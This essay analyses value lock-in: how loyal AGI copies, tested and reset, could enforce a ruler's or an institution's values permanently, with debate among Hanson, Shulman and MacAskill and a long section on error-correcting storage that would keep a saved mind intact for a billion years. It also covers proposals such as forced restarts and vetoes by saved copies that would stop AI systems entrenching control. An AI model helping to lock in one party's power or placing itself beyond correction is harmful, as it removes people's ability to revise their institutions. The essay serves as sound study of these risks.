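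As Hanson reads him, Shulman assumes that a mind's values fit into a small file, which takes almost no resources to include in every copy. Hanson doubts that anyone could separate values from the rest of a large mind so neatly. The parts of a large system also adapt to different local conditions, and their values may change as they do. Finding and removing those differences could take a lot of resources.

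His evidence is that values are more integrated within one animal's brain than across a family or a species, and more integrated within a team or firm than across a nation. If sharing values were easy and very useful at every scale, evolution and economic competition should have produced more of it at large scales.

But the members of a family or nation differ from the start, unlike copies of one saved state. The cells of an animal's body may be a better comparison, since they descend from one cell and carry almost the same genes. Trillions of them cooperate, but they still sometimes become cancerous, so a common origin reduces the need for policing without removing it.

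Hanson also thinks that groups can get most of the benefits of coordination through property, contracts and trade, without shared values, and he sees "no coordinate-by-values free lunch." An em would not need to love a superorganism to agree, before its creation, that it will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its computing. Ems would need enforceable property rights anyway, to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, and extending those rights to dealings among copies of the same mind would take little extra effort.

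Hanson has a strong reply to Shulman's prediction that competition would favour superorganisms. He accepts that all the workers in some range of jobs might be copies of one highly trained em, and that this would help them coordinate a little better, but he sees no reason for such copying to spread to a whole civilisation.

This reply is weaker against a ruler who wants loyalty for its own sake and can afford it. Contracts could keep the country's bakeries and building firms running, but somebody has to enforce them. A palace guard who serves only for pay may listen to a conspirator who offers more. The ruler could leave most of the economy to contracts and use loyal copies only in the courts, the police and the army, and would then have far fewer copies to keep loyal.

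Hanson also expects that making an emulation much more loyal than people already are would weaken something else, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to work in loyal teams. That loss would matter more in a general than in a clerk. The objection is weaker if the copies are newly designed minds, since evolution has not already made the easy improvements to those.

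### One mind for every job

The 2011 reply also describes a conflict between keeping copies uniform and letting them adapt. If the administration deletes every official after a short shift, no official ever becomes an expert. If some copies instead spend years in the tax office and others in the army, each group learns things the other does not, and Hanson thinks there may be no easy way to merge what they learned into a single mind.

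The ruler could look for the one mind that does best on average across all the jobs. As Hanson points out, that mind may be much worse at each job than the best specialist in it. If it did every job 70 per cent as well, the ruler would need about 43 per cent more copies to do the same work. But if nobody stayed in a field long enough to improve it, more copies would not make up for the lost innovation.

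Shulman proposed a way for a uniform workforce to improve. An organisation would educate thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the most successful as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. This keeps everything the winner learned but loses whatever the others discovered. It also creates a new way for values to drift. For example, if the best tax inspectors tend to be slightly less devout than the others, selecting for skill will gradually make the whole service less devout, unless the testers also select for devotion.

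Newly designed minds might avoid part of this conflict. Developers already train a single neural network on many machines at once and combine the results into one set of weights, but nobody knows how to do the same with human brains. However, merging what a million officials learned would also merge any changes in their values, so the administration would have to test the merged mind as carefully as any other revision.

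As a compromise, the ruler could keep a few hundred specialised templates, all descended from the same original. The testers would have a few hundred minds to examine instead of one. To stop the templates' values from drifting apart, the ruler could rely on the central source of rulings that *AGI and Lock-in* favours. The officials could then differ in their skills as long as they all accepted the rulings.

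Any remaining inefficiency would hurt the ruler more if there were rivals. If a rival economy with free specialists grew by 3 per cent a year and the ruler's by 2 per cent, the rival economy would grow relative to the ruler's by a factor of about 2.7 in a century and about 17,000 in a thousand years. With no rivals, the ruler's country would merely be poorer than it could have been.

### A single culture with nothing to correct it

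Hanson's recent work is about whole cultures. He uses "cultural drift", which is different from value drift, to mean that a society's norms move away from those that would help it survive and grow, even if its members approve of every step.

Robin Hanson explains the idea in an interview, Nothing Human's *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. Cultures stay viable most easily when there are many of them, bad norms soon ruin those that adopt them, conditions change slowly, and each culture rarely changes at random. In 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures living close to starvation. They distrusted change, and the world economy took about a thousand years to double. Today it doubles in under twenty years, and young people deliberately try to change their culture. Elites everywhere share much the same norms, and wealth and peace protect societies from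 the effects of their mistakes.

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson argues that digital minds made in our image would also take their key norms from a culture, so they would not automatically escape cultural drift. He expects them to face stronger selection, because people could make them faster than the economy could grow, pushing their wages down to subsistence. But he sees no reason to expect less internal drift if they inherit our mix of caution and admiration for cultural activists.

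The ruler's administration would do well on two of the four conditions. Resets would nearly eliminate random change among the officials, and a freeze on technology would slow the change in their surroundings. The administration would do as badly as possible on the other two, because it would have one culture instead of hundreds of thousands and, if it had no rivals, nobody would take over its territory when its norms stopped working.

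Hanson's model therefore suggests that the scheme could also fail without the copies ever changing their minds. They might go on enforcing a rule that had become ruinous, perhaps one that stopped engineers from repairing the power stations the copies ran on, until the government collapsed. The ruler's values would not have been locked in, because whoever came next would probably hold others. *AGI and Lock-in* answers that an institution could store the means to rebuild itself, but rebuilding would not help if it then enforced the same rule. To survive, it would need to change its methods while keeping its aims, which it could not do if the ruler had treated the ruinous rule as an aim in itself.

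Hanson also criticises attempts to keep AI in line with human values, arguing that digital minds forced to follow human culture will follow it into decline. This is a problem for copies that serve the present wishes of a ruler or a public, but not for copies that serve values saved long ago, because they ignore later changes in the culture.

Hanson would prefer more competition. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that people will let capitalism shape AI cultures, which could end cultural drift by rewarding norms that work. This would not preserve any particular values, and Hanson doesn't think it should. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he responds to the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that an AI's makers can learn little from its training about what it will want once it is powerful. Hanson replies that the same reasoning would condemn any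 descendants who change, including human ones, since culture makes people very pliable. But he also doubts that past training predicts nothing about what an AI will later want. If training does predict something, a ruler has a better chance of making loyal copies.

In an October 2026 post, Hanson warned that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

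### Takeover or competition

In his 2022 review, Hanson complains that MacAskill mixes up two ways in which values might stop changing. In the first, a power with stable values takes over the world and suppresses everything else. In the second, many groups with changing values compete in a stable universe without a ruler, and the values that help their holders most eventually become the most common.

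Loyal copies could keep a ruler's values in force after a takeover. If the ruler still had competitors, the copies would preserve those values only if the values were competitive. A ruler whose religion required every factory to close for half the year could preserve that religion perfectly in the copies and still lose to neighbours who worked all year.

Hanson doubts that a takeover is likely, mainly because he doubts that one AI will suddenly outgrow all the others. But in an Overcoming Bias post on world government, he grants that a government with no outside threats could more easily preserve itself, even if it was harmful. That comes close to the third premise of *AGI and Lock-in*. He has also argued, in *Will World Government Rot?*, that global governance may make the whole world system decay faster. History can't show which effect would be stronger, because every government so far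 has had rivals.

Hanson mainly worries that people will create a dominant power in order to prevent lock-in. MacAskill wants to preserve many different values while humanity spends perhaps centuries working out which are best, and he suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson had already attacked the idea of a long period of reflection in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021). He replies that any body strong enough to enforce such limits might lock in values itself. Loyal copies would make ideal inspectors for that body because no one could bribe them and they would never retire, but someone would have to persuade them to give up their power when the reflection ended.

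MacAskill's best answer is that doing nothing carries a similar risk. Hanson accepts that unregulated competition may also make values converge in the long run, and nobody would have chosen the values that won. His case therefore depends on what he calls a guess, that values would converge much faster under central regulation. An agency that only counted populations would also need far less power than a world government with its own army.

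Hanson's own remedy for cultural drift carries the same danger. He favours futarchy, a form of government he invented, in which betting markets help choose the policies most likely to achieve an agreed goal. In the interview, he suggests giving such a government a goal that people could treat as sacred, such as having a million people live in space as soon as possible. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admits he had missed the most worrying possibility, a competent world government with bad goals.

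## The case that some permanence is needed

Open competition among digital minds, which Hanson prefers to central control, might be very hard to live through. Wars, revolutions and seizures of property have recurred throughout history. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if these events kept recurring at the usual intervals, but sped up to match the pace of digital minds, a normal human lifespan would contain far more of them than anyone could expect to survive. They conclude that people would need an "ultra-stable peace" and equally stable protection for their livelihoods.

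Suppose a country's inhabitants are digital minds that run a thousand times faster than people, the speed Hanson considers typical, and the country suffers one upheaval for every hundred years they experience. A human who lived there for eighty years would face 800 upheavals. If the human had a 99 per cent chance of surviving each one, the chance of surviving them all would be about 1 in 3,100.

This assumes that politics speeds up as much as thought does. Armies would still have to cross land and factories would take months to build, so conquest might be much rarer than the arithmetic suggests. But an attacker in a digital economy may not need an army. Bostrom and Shulman point out that massacring a human population destroys what a country produces, whereas a hacker could replace a population of digital minds and leave the computers running for the conqueror to use.

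Elections would also be fragile, because anyone who could mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause could add a million votes by making a million copies. Bostrom and Shulman think societies would have to either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds. They expect that without any regulation, the values of today's governments and voters would give way to whatever reproduces fastest in the very short run.

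On this view, lock-in is dangerous when it makes the wrong things permanent, but a society that makes nothing permanent will not stay free or safe for long. According to Bostrom and Shulman, exact copies of a committed mind could enforce tyranny, but they could also enforce minority rights or the renunciation of war. A court staffed by copies committed to protecting a small sect's schools would be as hard to bribe or frighten as the ruler's religious court.

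Rival countries could use such minds as "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement between them. Each side would have to trust that the other had not hidden a flaw in the system. If they built it together, the country with less expertise might miss one. Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest that this country design the bot and the more expert one inspect it. This works only if the less expert country can build a capable enough system.

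### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion about culture. He expects that, if nobody intervenes, the ideologies that bring the most military power and try to eliminate their rivals will suppress all the others. To prevent this, he argues, people would have to make some institutions and ideas permanent, such as certain forms of free speech. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people have to lock in a few things to stop someone from locking in nearly everything.

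MacAskill does not think that a society's faster growth or higher birth rate shows that its values are better. He would rather people changed their values through argument and empathy, but he admits that these are easily overpowered. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether another thousand years of moral change might undo whatever people have been lucky enough to get right. MacAskill replied that moral change isn't a random walk, because good arguments do affect what people believe, but he called them a weak force. Good arguments would therefore need time and some protection from stronger forces.

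The long reflection is a proposal to provide both. Humanity would first make extinction and other permanent disasters very unlikely. It would then put off irreversible decisions, such as settling other stars, while people debated what a good future would be. Hanson called the idea crazy, and its supporters disagree about how long the reflection should last. Ord suggested centuries or more, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill, in 2018, perhaps a million.

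MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, treats the long reflection as one possible form of "viatopia", his word for a state of the world from which society can steer towards a near-best future. He thinks people today have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so committing to one vision now would be a great mistake.

Reaching the long reflection might already require many of the decisions it is supposed to postpone. EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry reports the objection that nobody could remove almost all risk of disaster without first making large, irreversible choices about global governance, space and the enhancement of human minds. For example, if loyal copies police a worldwide ban on dangerous weapons, someone has to decide at the start who commands them, and Hanson's warning about central powers applies to that commander.

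This objection makes the paradox a matter of degree, since some irreversible choices leave many more options open than others. A permanent ban on engineered plagues, for example, rules out very little that anyone wants, far less than a permanent state church would.

Other critics doubt that the time would be well spent. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restricting physical progress could make people less rational and so hold back moral progress. *The Long (Self-)Correction* denies that a shortage of time is humanity's main problem, because people who reason badly may reason just as badly for a million years, even with AI that sincerely helps them. This is a serious problem for a worldwide debate and a worse one for a ruler who reflects alone, because nobody else can catch the ruler's mistakes.

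*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, criticises MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and paying little attention to the institutions that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse. Whether copying minds favours one religion or a hundred depends on who may make copies and what those copies enforce.

### Fixed procedures, open outcomes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an AGI-based institution could preserve democratic decision-making, among other things. The procedure would be permanent, but citizens could still use it to change the law. Its designers would choose which sources of change to allow and make the institution stable against all others. If citizens voted to permit divorce, the copies in the courts would start granting divorces the next morning. If a general threatened the judges, or the copies' own values began to drift,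 the law would stay as it was. Tests and resets would then protect the citizens' power to change the law.

In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill suggests locking in a process of deliberation that allows experiments, rather than a particular result. He draws on the example of the convention that wrote the United States Constitution.

Votes are fairly easy to specify as a source of change, but somebody still has to decide who counts as a voter. A ruler who could design the citizens could hold free elections every year and never lose one. The institution would therefore also need fixed rules about who may create minds and what opinions those minds may be given.

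Moral argument is much harder to specify. Copies meant to change the law when they hear a good argument have to distinguish it from manipulation, and they will do so using the standards their makers gave them. If the ruler made them, an argument against the ruler's religion may never count as good. They could instead accept any argument that persuaded a large assembly of independent citizens, but then the institution would have to protect the citizens' independence too.

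The list of permitted sources could also contain a mistake, which would be permanent if nobody could amend the list. But if citizens could amend it by a simple vote, a temporary majority could abolish voting. Many constitutions make amendment possible but difficult, and a copy-run institution could do the same, with the advantage that its officials would never quietly ignore the rules.

### One person's mistakes

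A single principal's moral errors would last as long as the principal's other beliefs, and nobody with power would hold a rival view that might expose those errors. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill says that any single actor probably has the wrong moral view, even after reflection. He expects sole rulers to do worse than average, because past ones include Stalin, Hitler and Mao. Wiblin adds that people who gain influence stop getting the pushback that improves their ideas.

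Outsiders have often forced such corrections. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) describes how the Mormon Church gave up polygamy, which had been a defining feature of the church, under heavy pressure from the United States government. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. The paper uses the story to warn that moral agreement can result from pressure rather than reflection. The story is also an example of a religious authority revising its marriage law because an outsider could force it to. Nobody could put that kind of pressure on the ruler's court when it decided the case of the two wives.

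People inside a society can also force a correction. Moorhouse and MacAskill attribute much past moral progress to mistreated groups that protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. If the ruler's copies have moral claims of their own, they would be very unlikely to raise them.

Deaths may also matter for progress. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances when an older generation dies and a new one with better views replaces it. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill asks whether moral progress also needs new minds that form their views without too much steering. An administration that always restarts the same mind would never have new minds of this kind.

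### Would a ruler reflect well?

The ruler might still find the mistakes without help. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a very good future. These readers expected the dictator to work out what is truly valuable, come to want it, and mostly bring it about.

Much moral disagreement comes from mistakes about facts or errors in reasoning, and superintelligent advisers could correct both. A ruler could also run billions of simulated reflections, each starting from a different point and lasting for what felt like millions of years. If they all reached the same conclusion, the ruler would have more evidence for it than any philosopher has ever had for a moral view. The ruler would also be so rich that satisfying every selfish wish might use only a tiny part of the available resources, leaving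 the rest for other people's good.

The argument from wealth is the weakest of these, because a person's selfish wishes may never run out. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who always wants more shrines to their own image, and a ruler with a state religion could plausibly want this. They also estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, about 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return.

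People with very different outlooks agree on the value of health and wealth, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this agreement is a misleading sign that reflection would bring them even closer, because health and wealth help with almost any goal. They compare reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

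Whether reflective people would converge also depends on what morality is. According to moral realism, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If so, good reasoners are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the truth to strike most people as very strange. A ruler might learn it and not care. If believing a moral truth automatically gives a person some motive to act on it, the ruler might prefer not to learn it.

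If moral realism is false, reflection has no fixed endpoint, and its outcome depends on the ruler's starting views and which ways of thinking the ruler trusts. Even if two people became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, they would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason to expect different people to settle such questions in the same way.

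These arguments apply to free societies too, and Moorhouse and MacAskill don't expect a free society to converge on the right view. They place more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly ordinary utopia, while a small group wants as many happy lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the small group all the other galaxies within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such trade might help even if the people with the right view held only a millionth of the power. Under a single ruler, nobody else has anything to offer in trade, so the outcome depends on that ruler's values.

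One advantage of a sole ruler is that there would be no rivals to exchange threats with. When several groups bargain, one of them can threaten to create something another finds horrible, such as a vast number of suffering animals, unless it gets its way. Forethought's essay warns that carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. But without rivals, nothing would limit the harm a cruel ruler could do, so this advantage is worth little unless the ruler is already fairly decent.

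Even if reflection would lead every careful thinker to the same good values, the ruler could refuse to reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that today's politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong. People also decline to act on the conclusions they suspect reflection would reach. For example, someone may suspect that years of ethical thought would favour giving their money to strangers, but still spend it on a birthday present for their partner.

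A ruler with loyal copies could impose this refusal on everyone, keeping the argument about souls from citizens as well as judges. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill accepts that a dictator might reflect at length or later give up power, but he thinks extensive reflection is less likely under a dictatorship because the dictator never has to hear an opposing view. So the hope of convergence helps only if the ruler wants the values that reflection would reach and lets other people inquire too. But copies that serve the saved values would treat that inquiry as a threat.

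### Ways to keep the order open

Expiry dates are the simplest way to make a copy-run government reconsider its rules. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after, say, twenty years unless people reauthorise them. He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

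The period could also depend on how much computing has taken place, which would better match the time digital minds experience. Copies running at a thousand times human speed would live under a twenty-year law for 20,000 years of their own time. If the law instead expired after twenty years as the copies experienced them, it would come up for renewal about once a week, too often for any human citizen to follow the debate.

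An expiry date on a law guarantees only that somebody will decide again whether to keep it. Intelsat's members were separate governments, and each could refuse the new terms. If the voters are the ruler's copies, or if the ruler designed them, they will renew the law every time.

Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* proposes starting with a very short commitment. The country leading in AI might stop frontier development for one month, then decide near the end whether it needed another. Or it might invite every country to a one-month convention, which could adopt a one-year constitution while talks continued. Each extension would rest on better information than the last. MacAskill points out that repeated short extensions can also let a temporary government reach lock-in escape velocity. A ruler who asks for one more year to reflect may sincerely need it or may be using it to train more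 police, and citizens might not be able to tell which until it was too late to refuse.

Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent lock-in, suggests building weaknesses into digital minds. Engineers could add random changes to an AI's weights so that it could not keep a policy fixed forever, but this would probably also make it worse at useful work. They could limit its lifespan. They could also force it to restart regularly, so that it briefly lost control and others had a chance to act.

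A forced restart could also help the ruler, whose scheme already uses resets to keep the original values. A restart makes change possible only if someone outside the administration controls it and is strong enough to act before the copies regain control. Formation Research accepts that a built-in restart would fail against a mind able to redesign itself.

Bostrom and Shulman propose protecting digital minds by giving an earlier saved state a veto, but this has a similar weakness. The veto is meant to catch changes that protect themselves. In MacAskill's example, someone chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep wanting this, and afterwards has no wish to go back. A copy saved before the change does not share the new desire, so it can see what obedience has done to its later self and veto the change.

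Suppose the saved copy was made on the ruler's first day in power, and the proposed change is the ruler's loss of faith after thirty years of honest thought. The copy believes its successor has abandoned the most important truth there is, so it vetoes the change. This is the same procedure that protected the teacher's follower. The dominant power in MacAskill's example uses almost the same check to make its constitution permanent.

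The veto therefore protects whichever values came first. This helps when criminals or an employer are pressing someone to change, but does harm when the original values were wrong. A weaker veto could limit that harm, for example by letting the saved copy delay a change for a year and demand an explanation, but not block it forever. Saved copies of many different people could also share the veto, so that no single person's errors decided the outcome, but a ruler who agreed to that would no longer be the only principal.

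## Can stored values survive for a billion years?

A saved mind can defend a state religion or a minority's schools only if its file is intact when it is needed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think error correction could keep such a file free of errors for billions of years. The mathematics behind this is strong, but the most impressive figures depend on errors occurring independently in each copy, and in real hardware they often don't.

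### Repetition and better codes

The simplest method is to store every bit, each 0 or 1 in the file, three times. If one copy flips, the machine changes it back to match the other two. The machine has to do this regularly, because if a second copy of the same bit flipped before the next repair, the wrong value would be in the majority.

Voting among copies only works on discrete data. If a mind's file held continuous quantities, each copy would drift by a slightly different amount and no two would match. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that almost all current AI runs on discrete numbers, and that discrete computation can approximate continuous computation to any desired precision.

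Repeating data makes errors rarer, but each further reduction requires more copies. Claude Shannon showed in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) that other codes can avoid this growth. According to his noisy-channel theorem, every communication line with random errors has a capacity, a maximum rate at which it can carry information reliably. Below that rate, some code can make the chance of an error as small as the sender wants while the extra data remains a fixed proportion of the message. No code can do this at rates above capacity. The same reasoning applies to storage, which is a way of sending a message to the future.

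In one of Shannon's examples, a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. Its capacity is 919 bits a second, so protection against errors takes up only about 8 per cent of the line's digits. The sender has to encode the message in long blocks, because the proportion of errors is much more predictable in a long block than in a short one.

Shannon describes a small code by Richard Hamming that can correct a flipped digit using fewer digits than repetition. Each block has seven digits, four for the message and three for checking. Each check digit belongs to a different one of three overlapping groups of four, and the sender chooses it so that its group contains an even number of 1s. If one digit flips, the groups that contain it become odd, and the pattern of odd and even groups gives the digit's position. If the sixth digit flips, for example, the first and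 second groups become odd while the third stays even. Writing 1 for odd and 0 for even gives 110, which is six in binary. This code uses 1.75 digits per message digit, while triple repetition uses three.

Shannon proved that codes close to the limit exist without showing how to build them. The best modern codes now approach it.

### Repairs by faulty machines

Shannon's receiver decodes the message without making mistakes. The ruler's archive could not rely on error-free decoding, because the circuits that count the votes can fail too. In his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine made entirely of unreliable parts can still compute reliably.

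He first considered a memory that holds one bit and has a small chance of flipping it in each cycle. However small that chance is, the memory eventually becomes as likely to be wrong as right, so it no longer holds any information. He then supposed that three identical machines do the same calculation and a voting part passes on the majority's answer. If each machine is wrong 1 per cent of the time, at least two will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. A voting part that fails in 0.1 per cent of cases brings the total to about 0.13 per cent. The error rate therefore stays close to that of the voting part and doesn't build up from one stage to the next. This only works if the parts are good enough. If the voting part fails more than one time in six, repeated voting makes the answers worse until they are random.

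Von Neumann's first design roughly tripled the number of parts with each additional step in a calculation. After 160 steps it would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, which he put at slightly more than the number of electrons in the universe. His second design, multiplexing, sends each signal along a bundle of lines. The bundle counts as a 1 if at least 93 per cent of its lines are on, and as a 0 if at most 7 per cent are. Between steps, voting parts compare lines from different places in the bundle and correct stray lines to match the majority.

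If parts fail once in every 200 operations, a bundle of 10,000 lines has a chance of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of malfunctioning at any given step. With 20,000 lines, the chance is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹. Because doubling the bundle cuts the risk so much, the extra hardware needed per operation grows only as the logarithm of the number of operations. A calculation of a trillion operations needs about twice as much extra hardware per operation as one of a million.

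Von Neumann argued informally that a logarithmic factor of extra hardware is enough. In *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, Pippenger (1986) credits the rigorous proof to Dobrushin and Ortyukov, and reports his own result that almost all functions need only a constant factor. Some functions do need the logarithmic factor, and Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) proved this for deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, replacing a doubtful step in an earlier proof.

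Storing data is easier than computing with it. Taylor's *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) shows that the builder of a memory can make the chance of losing data as small as desired at a fixed level of redundancy, even if parts fail permanently, as long as someone regularly replaces them. Kuznetsov's *Information Storage in a Memory Assembled from Unreliable Components* (1973) proves that this chance can fall exponentially as the code blocks get longer, even when the correcting circuits also make random errors.

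These results assumed that parts fail independently. *Reliable Memories Built from Unreliable Components Based on Expander Graphs* (Chilappagari and Vasic, 2007) weakened this assumption by describing a memory that survives any pattern of failures, provided that no more than a fixed fraction of its parts fail at once. Independent failures in a large memory almost always stay within this limit, just as a million coin tosses almost never give 60 per cent heads. A fire in the building would exceed the limit because it would destroy too many parts at once.

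### A petabyte for a billion years

*AGI and Lock-in* links to a worked example by Finnveden. Suppose the ruler's saved mind fills one petabyte, which is a million gigabytes or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. Each stored bit has a chance of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of flipping on any day, a figure for ordinary working memory. Once a day, a machine compares the copies of each bit and sets them all to the majority value. The file gains a wrong bit only if most copies of the same bit flip between two repairs. The expected number of wrong bits is then approximately

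B × D × C(N, k) × pᵏ

where B is the number of bits in the file, D is the number of days, N is the number of copies of each bit and p is the daily chance of a flip. The smallest majority is k = (N + 1)/2, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. A billion years has about 3.65 × 10¹¹ days.

With one copy, there is nothing to compare it with, so errors can't be corrected. The average bit flips about 5.5 times, and 0.4 per cent of bits never flip. About half the file ends up wrong, so like von Neumann's memory, it no longer holds any information. With three copies, a bit ends up wrong only if two of its copies flip on the same day. The expected number of wrong bits is 8 × 10¹⁵ × 3.65 × 10¹¹ × 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or about two million. That is one bit in four billion, which might not affect the mind at all. With five copies, the expected number of wrong bits falls to 0.0001,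 so the file has a 99.99 per cent chance of having no errors.

Real hardware might be less reliable than Finnveden's figure. At 10⁻⁹ flips per bit per day, about 67 times as many, five copies are no longer enough but seven are:

| Copies of each bit | Wrong bits after a billion years, at 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day | Wrong bits after a billion years, at 10⁻⁹ flips per bit per day |
|---|---|---|
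| 1 | about half the file | about half the file |
| 3 | 2 million | 9 billion |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 29 |
| 7 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |

The size of the mind also matters little. If the file were as large as the two-zettabyte image of a human brain, five copies at Finnveden's rate would leave about 200 wrong bits on average, and seven would leave about 10⁻⁸.

An earthquake that destroyed the building would destroy all these copies, so Finnveden adds more sites. Suppose there are five, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of destruction on any day, and the administration replaces a lost site within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day is 10⁻¹⁵, which leaves a 99.96 per cent chance that at least one site is working throughout the billion years. Storing five copies of each bit at each of the five sites takes 25 petabytes. This would be a heavy burden for every file in the country, but it is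 manageable for the few minds that interpret the ruler's values. Codes more efficient than repetition would need less storage.

Lasting much longer also takes only a few more copies. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, prove that something can have a chance of surviving forever even if each copy of it faces a fixed risk in every period. The number of copies has to keep growing, but only as the logarithm of time. In Finnveden's example, three more sites would let the archive last a billion times as long at the same risk.

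But the repairs can never stop for long. Without the daily vote, flips would accumulate, and the first wrong bit would appear in the five-copy file after about 400 years on average, assuming the hardware lasted that long. Replacing lost sites slowly would do more damage. If replacement took a month instead of a day, the archive would lose all five sites an average of about 275 times in a billion years. Having eight sites would bring the chance of survival back above 99 per cent.

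So the file depends on a society that can supply power and spare parts for the whole billion years. Finnveden accepts this because the ruler would want such a society anyway.

### Hardware that fails in clusters

Finnveden's calculation multiplies the chance of one flip by the chance of another, which is valid only if the flips are independent. Over a billion years, about 2 × 10¹⁷ flips would occur across the five copies at one site. If one in a billion of those flips also changed two other copies of the same bit, that site's file would end up with about 200 million wrong bits.

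Errors in real storage do come in clusters. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that in a six-month study in 2007, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote about 97 petabytes of data and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted. Spread evenly over the six months, this is somewhat below Finnveden's daily rate. But CERN found only 500 errors, on 100 of its 3,000 machines. If those errors caused all the damage, each destroyed about a quarter of a megabyte on average, so a single error could easily have destroyed five copies stored side by side on one disk.

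The storage company NetApp tracked 1.53 million disk drives for 41 months and found more than 400,000 cases in which data no longer matched its checksum, a short number calculated from the data to reveal any change. A routine check that read all the data on the drives found 30,000 of these cases, which the equipment managing the disks had missed. One class of drive corrupted data ten times as often as another, so an archive that used the worse class at all five sites would have five weak copies.

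Processors can also produce wrong answers without warning, a fault called silent data corruption. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* puts the rate at about one in 1,000 machines at Meta. Causes include ageing parts and manufacturing defects. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) points out that such errors get past the error-correcting codes in computer memory. Those codes protect data from changing once it is in memory, so they would not catch a processor adding two numbers wrongly before the total is stored.

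Training a large AI model can use tens of thousands of chips for months, so even rare faults show up. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the work was unexpectedly interrupted every three hours on average. Engineers could see those failures and restart from a saved state. Silent errors, which occur without any alert, are rarer but harder to deal with. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that they could affect training every one to two weeks.

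In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied what these errors do to a model by running the same training on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service for miscalculating. Most of the errors were relatively small, but they could lead a model to settle on different weights and sometimes made its error rate jump during training. According to *TrainSDC*, the size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does, because some large errors fade as training continues while others distort later updates and leave lasting damage.

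The administration has to revise the clerks' saved state whenever the law changes. Different weights need not mean different values, but an error made during a revision is a worse problem for the ruler than a flipped bit in storage, because the archive will copy the error to every site and protect it for a billion years.

Repeating the calculation helps only if the second attempt can fail differently. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) examines permanent defects in the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI, whose effects can come and go with operating conditions. A chip with such a defect may give the same wrong answer twice. A fault can also change several bits at once. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports more than three million simulator hours of introducing faults into a model of a modern GPU, in which only a minority of the resulting bit-flips affected a single bit.

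The administration can deal with most of this by spreading its copies out. It could keep the copies of each bit on different disks, preferably from different makers, and regularly compare the files at all five sites, so that a majority vote would correct 200 million wrong bits at one site. It could also run each revision of the saved state on several separate machines. Ma and colleagues set up their training so that healthy machines would produce identical results, so any difference reveals a fault. Identical machines make this comparison easy, but they could share a design flaw that it would not reveal.

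### Events that reach every copy

Keeping the archive at five sites protects it from separate accidents, but not from events that destroy every copy at once. For the archive to have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, such events must have a probability below about 10⁻¹¹ a year, or one in 100 billion years. In Finnveden's example, each site is lost about once every three years, so no more than about one in 36 billion of those losses could come from a cause that also destroyed the other four sites.

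Ord estimates the natural risk to humanity at 1 in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million per year, which is 100,000 times too high for the archive. At that rate, the archive would have essentially no chance of lasting a billion years.

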